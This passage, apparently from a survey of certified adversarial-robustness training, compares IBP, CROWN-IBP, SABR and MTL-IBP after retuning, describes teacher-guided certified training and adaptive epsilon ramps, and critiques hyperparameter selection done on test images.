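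The 2021 result was thus close to the best anyone has since achieved with IBP on this network, even with 100 more epochs and 300 attempts. This makes it less likely that a much longer schedule would have lowered the verified error by several points. It doesn't settle the question, because the 2026 runs also used larger batches and fewer updates. Repeating one fixed recipe at 160, 260 and 2,000 epochs would be a better test.

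Retuning changed the ranking of the methods. At 8/255, all four contributed networks to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best for low standard error, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better when verified error mattered more. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP reached the combined front, but the older methods had been undertuned there too. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a standard error of 23.67% and a verified error of 39.06% after retuning, compared with 32.40% and 42.89% in *CTBENCH*.

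One experiment suggests that a good published schedule can make much of the search unnecessary, although finding the original settings also took work. Kaulen and colleagues kept the original MTL-IBP settings, including the schedule, and varied only the weight of the interval bounds in the loss. When checked with bounds that take little compute, the 20 resulting networks formed a front at 8/255 comparable to the one from the 300-run search. At 2/255, the full search did better on parts of the front.

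All these error rates are probably too low. Following common practice, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, which favours networks that happen to do well on those images. When they instead set aside a fifth of the training images for tuning, the test results were worse at nearly every point on the fronts. Training on fewer images may explain part of the drop. The search also favoured lucky runs because it trained each candidate only once.

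### Nominal epochs and teacher networks

The nominal phase is the simplest kind of warm start, since certified training then begins with a network that can already classify some images. Earlier work had used at most one nominal epoch. In the 2026 search, most of the listed networks used between two and five, and Kaulen and colleagues attribute MTL-IBP's better results at 2/255 to its longer nominal phase. The search allowed at most five nominal epochs, and two of the three MTL-IBP networks listed for 2/255 reached that limit, so a longer phase might have helped further. At 8/255, however, two of the three listed MTL-IBP networks had no nominal phase.

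A separately trained network can also guide certified training throughout. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, first trains a teacher network adversarially, then trains a second network of the same design to produce similar values in its last hidden layer while also minimizing a certified training loss. If the second network has interval bounds [l, u] for a unit and the teacher's value is t, the worst-case penalty is

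max((l − t)², (u − t)²)

With t = 0.3, the interval [0.2, 0.6] has a penalty of 0.09. Narrowing it to [0.2, 0.4] reduces the penalty to 0.01. Like the width penalty of Morawiecki and colleagues, the term therefore keeps the intervals narrow, but it also keeps them close to the teacher's values, which discourages the network from shrinking all its outputs towards zero. In the main version, De Palma softens the penalty by blending the interval bounds with the values at an adversarial input.

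De Palma found that using a teacher significantly improved the balance between accuracy and certified robustness. The method is designed to produce better networks rather than to shorten training, and training the teacher takes additional computation.

### Ramps that adapt to the network

A fixed ramp raises ε on schedule even if the network's bounds have become too loose. An adaptive ramp checks the bounds and raises ε only when they are tight enough. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) used an adaptive ramp to train image classifiers whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials, which are smooth curves with adjustable shapes, instead of ReLUs.

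Their classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, trained for 40 epochs with batches of 128. The worst-case loss, computed with IBP, entered the training at epoch 7. From then on, ε followed these rules:

1. Start at a tenth of the target radius.
2. After each epoch, measure certified accuracy on the first 2,000 test images.
3. If it is at least 80%, multiply ε by 1.25. Otherwise, multiply ε by 0.8.
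4. Keep ε between a hundredth of the target and the target itself.

For a target of 0.004, ε starts at 0.0004. Each successful epoch multiplies it by 1.25, and each failed epoch multiplies it by 0.8. A success and a failure cancel out because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so between its two limits ε depends only on how many more successes than failures there have been. Reaching the target takes 11 more successes than failures, which can happen around epoch 18 at the earliest.

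The proportional steps make the ramp start gently, as the exponential part of Shi and colleagues' ramp does. But under this rule ε may never reach the target. If certified accuracy stays near 80%, ε settles near the radius at which the network can certify 80% of the images. If accuracy stays below 80%, ε drops to the lower limit after 11 epochs, and training becomes almost the same as ordinary training.

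This may have happened on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images, and Albool and Shoukry report ordinary test accuracies of at least 48.2% for their CIFAR-10 networks. Any network near that figure would have missed the 80% threshold after every epoch. On GTSRB, ordinary accuracy was at least 88.9%, so certified accuracy could have reached the threshold.

The same threshold would not work at 8/255, the radius used with the long schedules. The best IBP networks certify about 35% of the CIFAR-10 test images at that radius, so ε would shrink from the beginning. The targets in these experiments were much smaller, from 0.001 to 0.004, or about a quarter of a brightness step to one step. Comparing certified accuracy with the network's current ordinary accuracy might work better, but the threshold would be another setting to tune.

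Albool and Shoukry trained networks to test a verification method. They used a linear ramp of 14 epochs on MNIST and did not compare the adaptive rule with a fixed ramp on the same dataset, so their results can't show whether adapting ε saves epochs or lowers verified error. The rule also uses test images to control training, so a fair comparison would need a separate validation set.

Albool and Shoukry went back to a fixed schedule for a network that controls a simulated running robot. Training lasted a million steps and penalized the squared width of the interval for each action. The radius and the penalty weight stayed at zero for the first 10% of the steps and then rose linearly until 60%, so the ramp again took half of the training. Both stayed constant after that.
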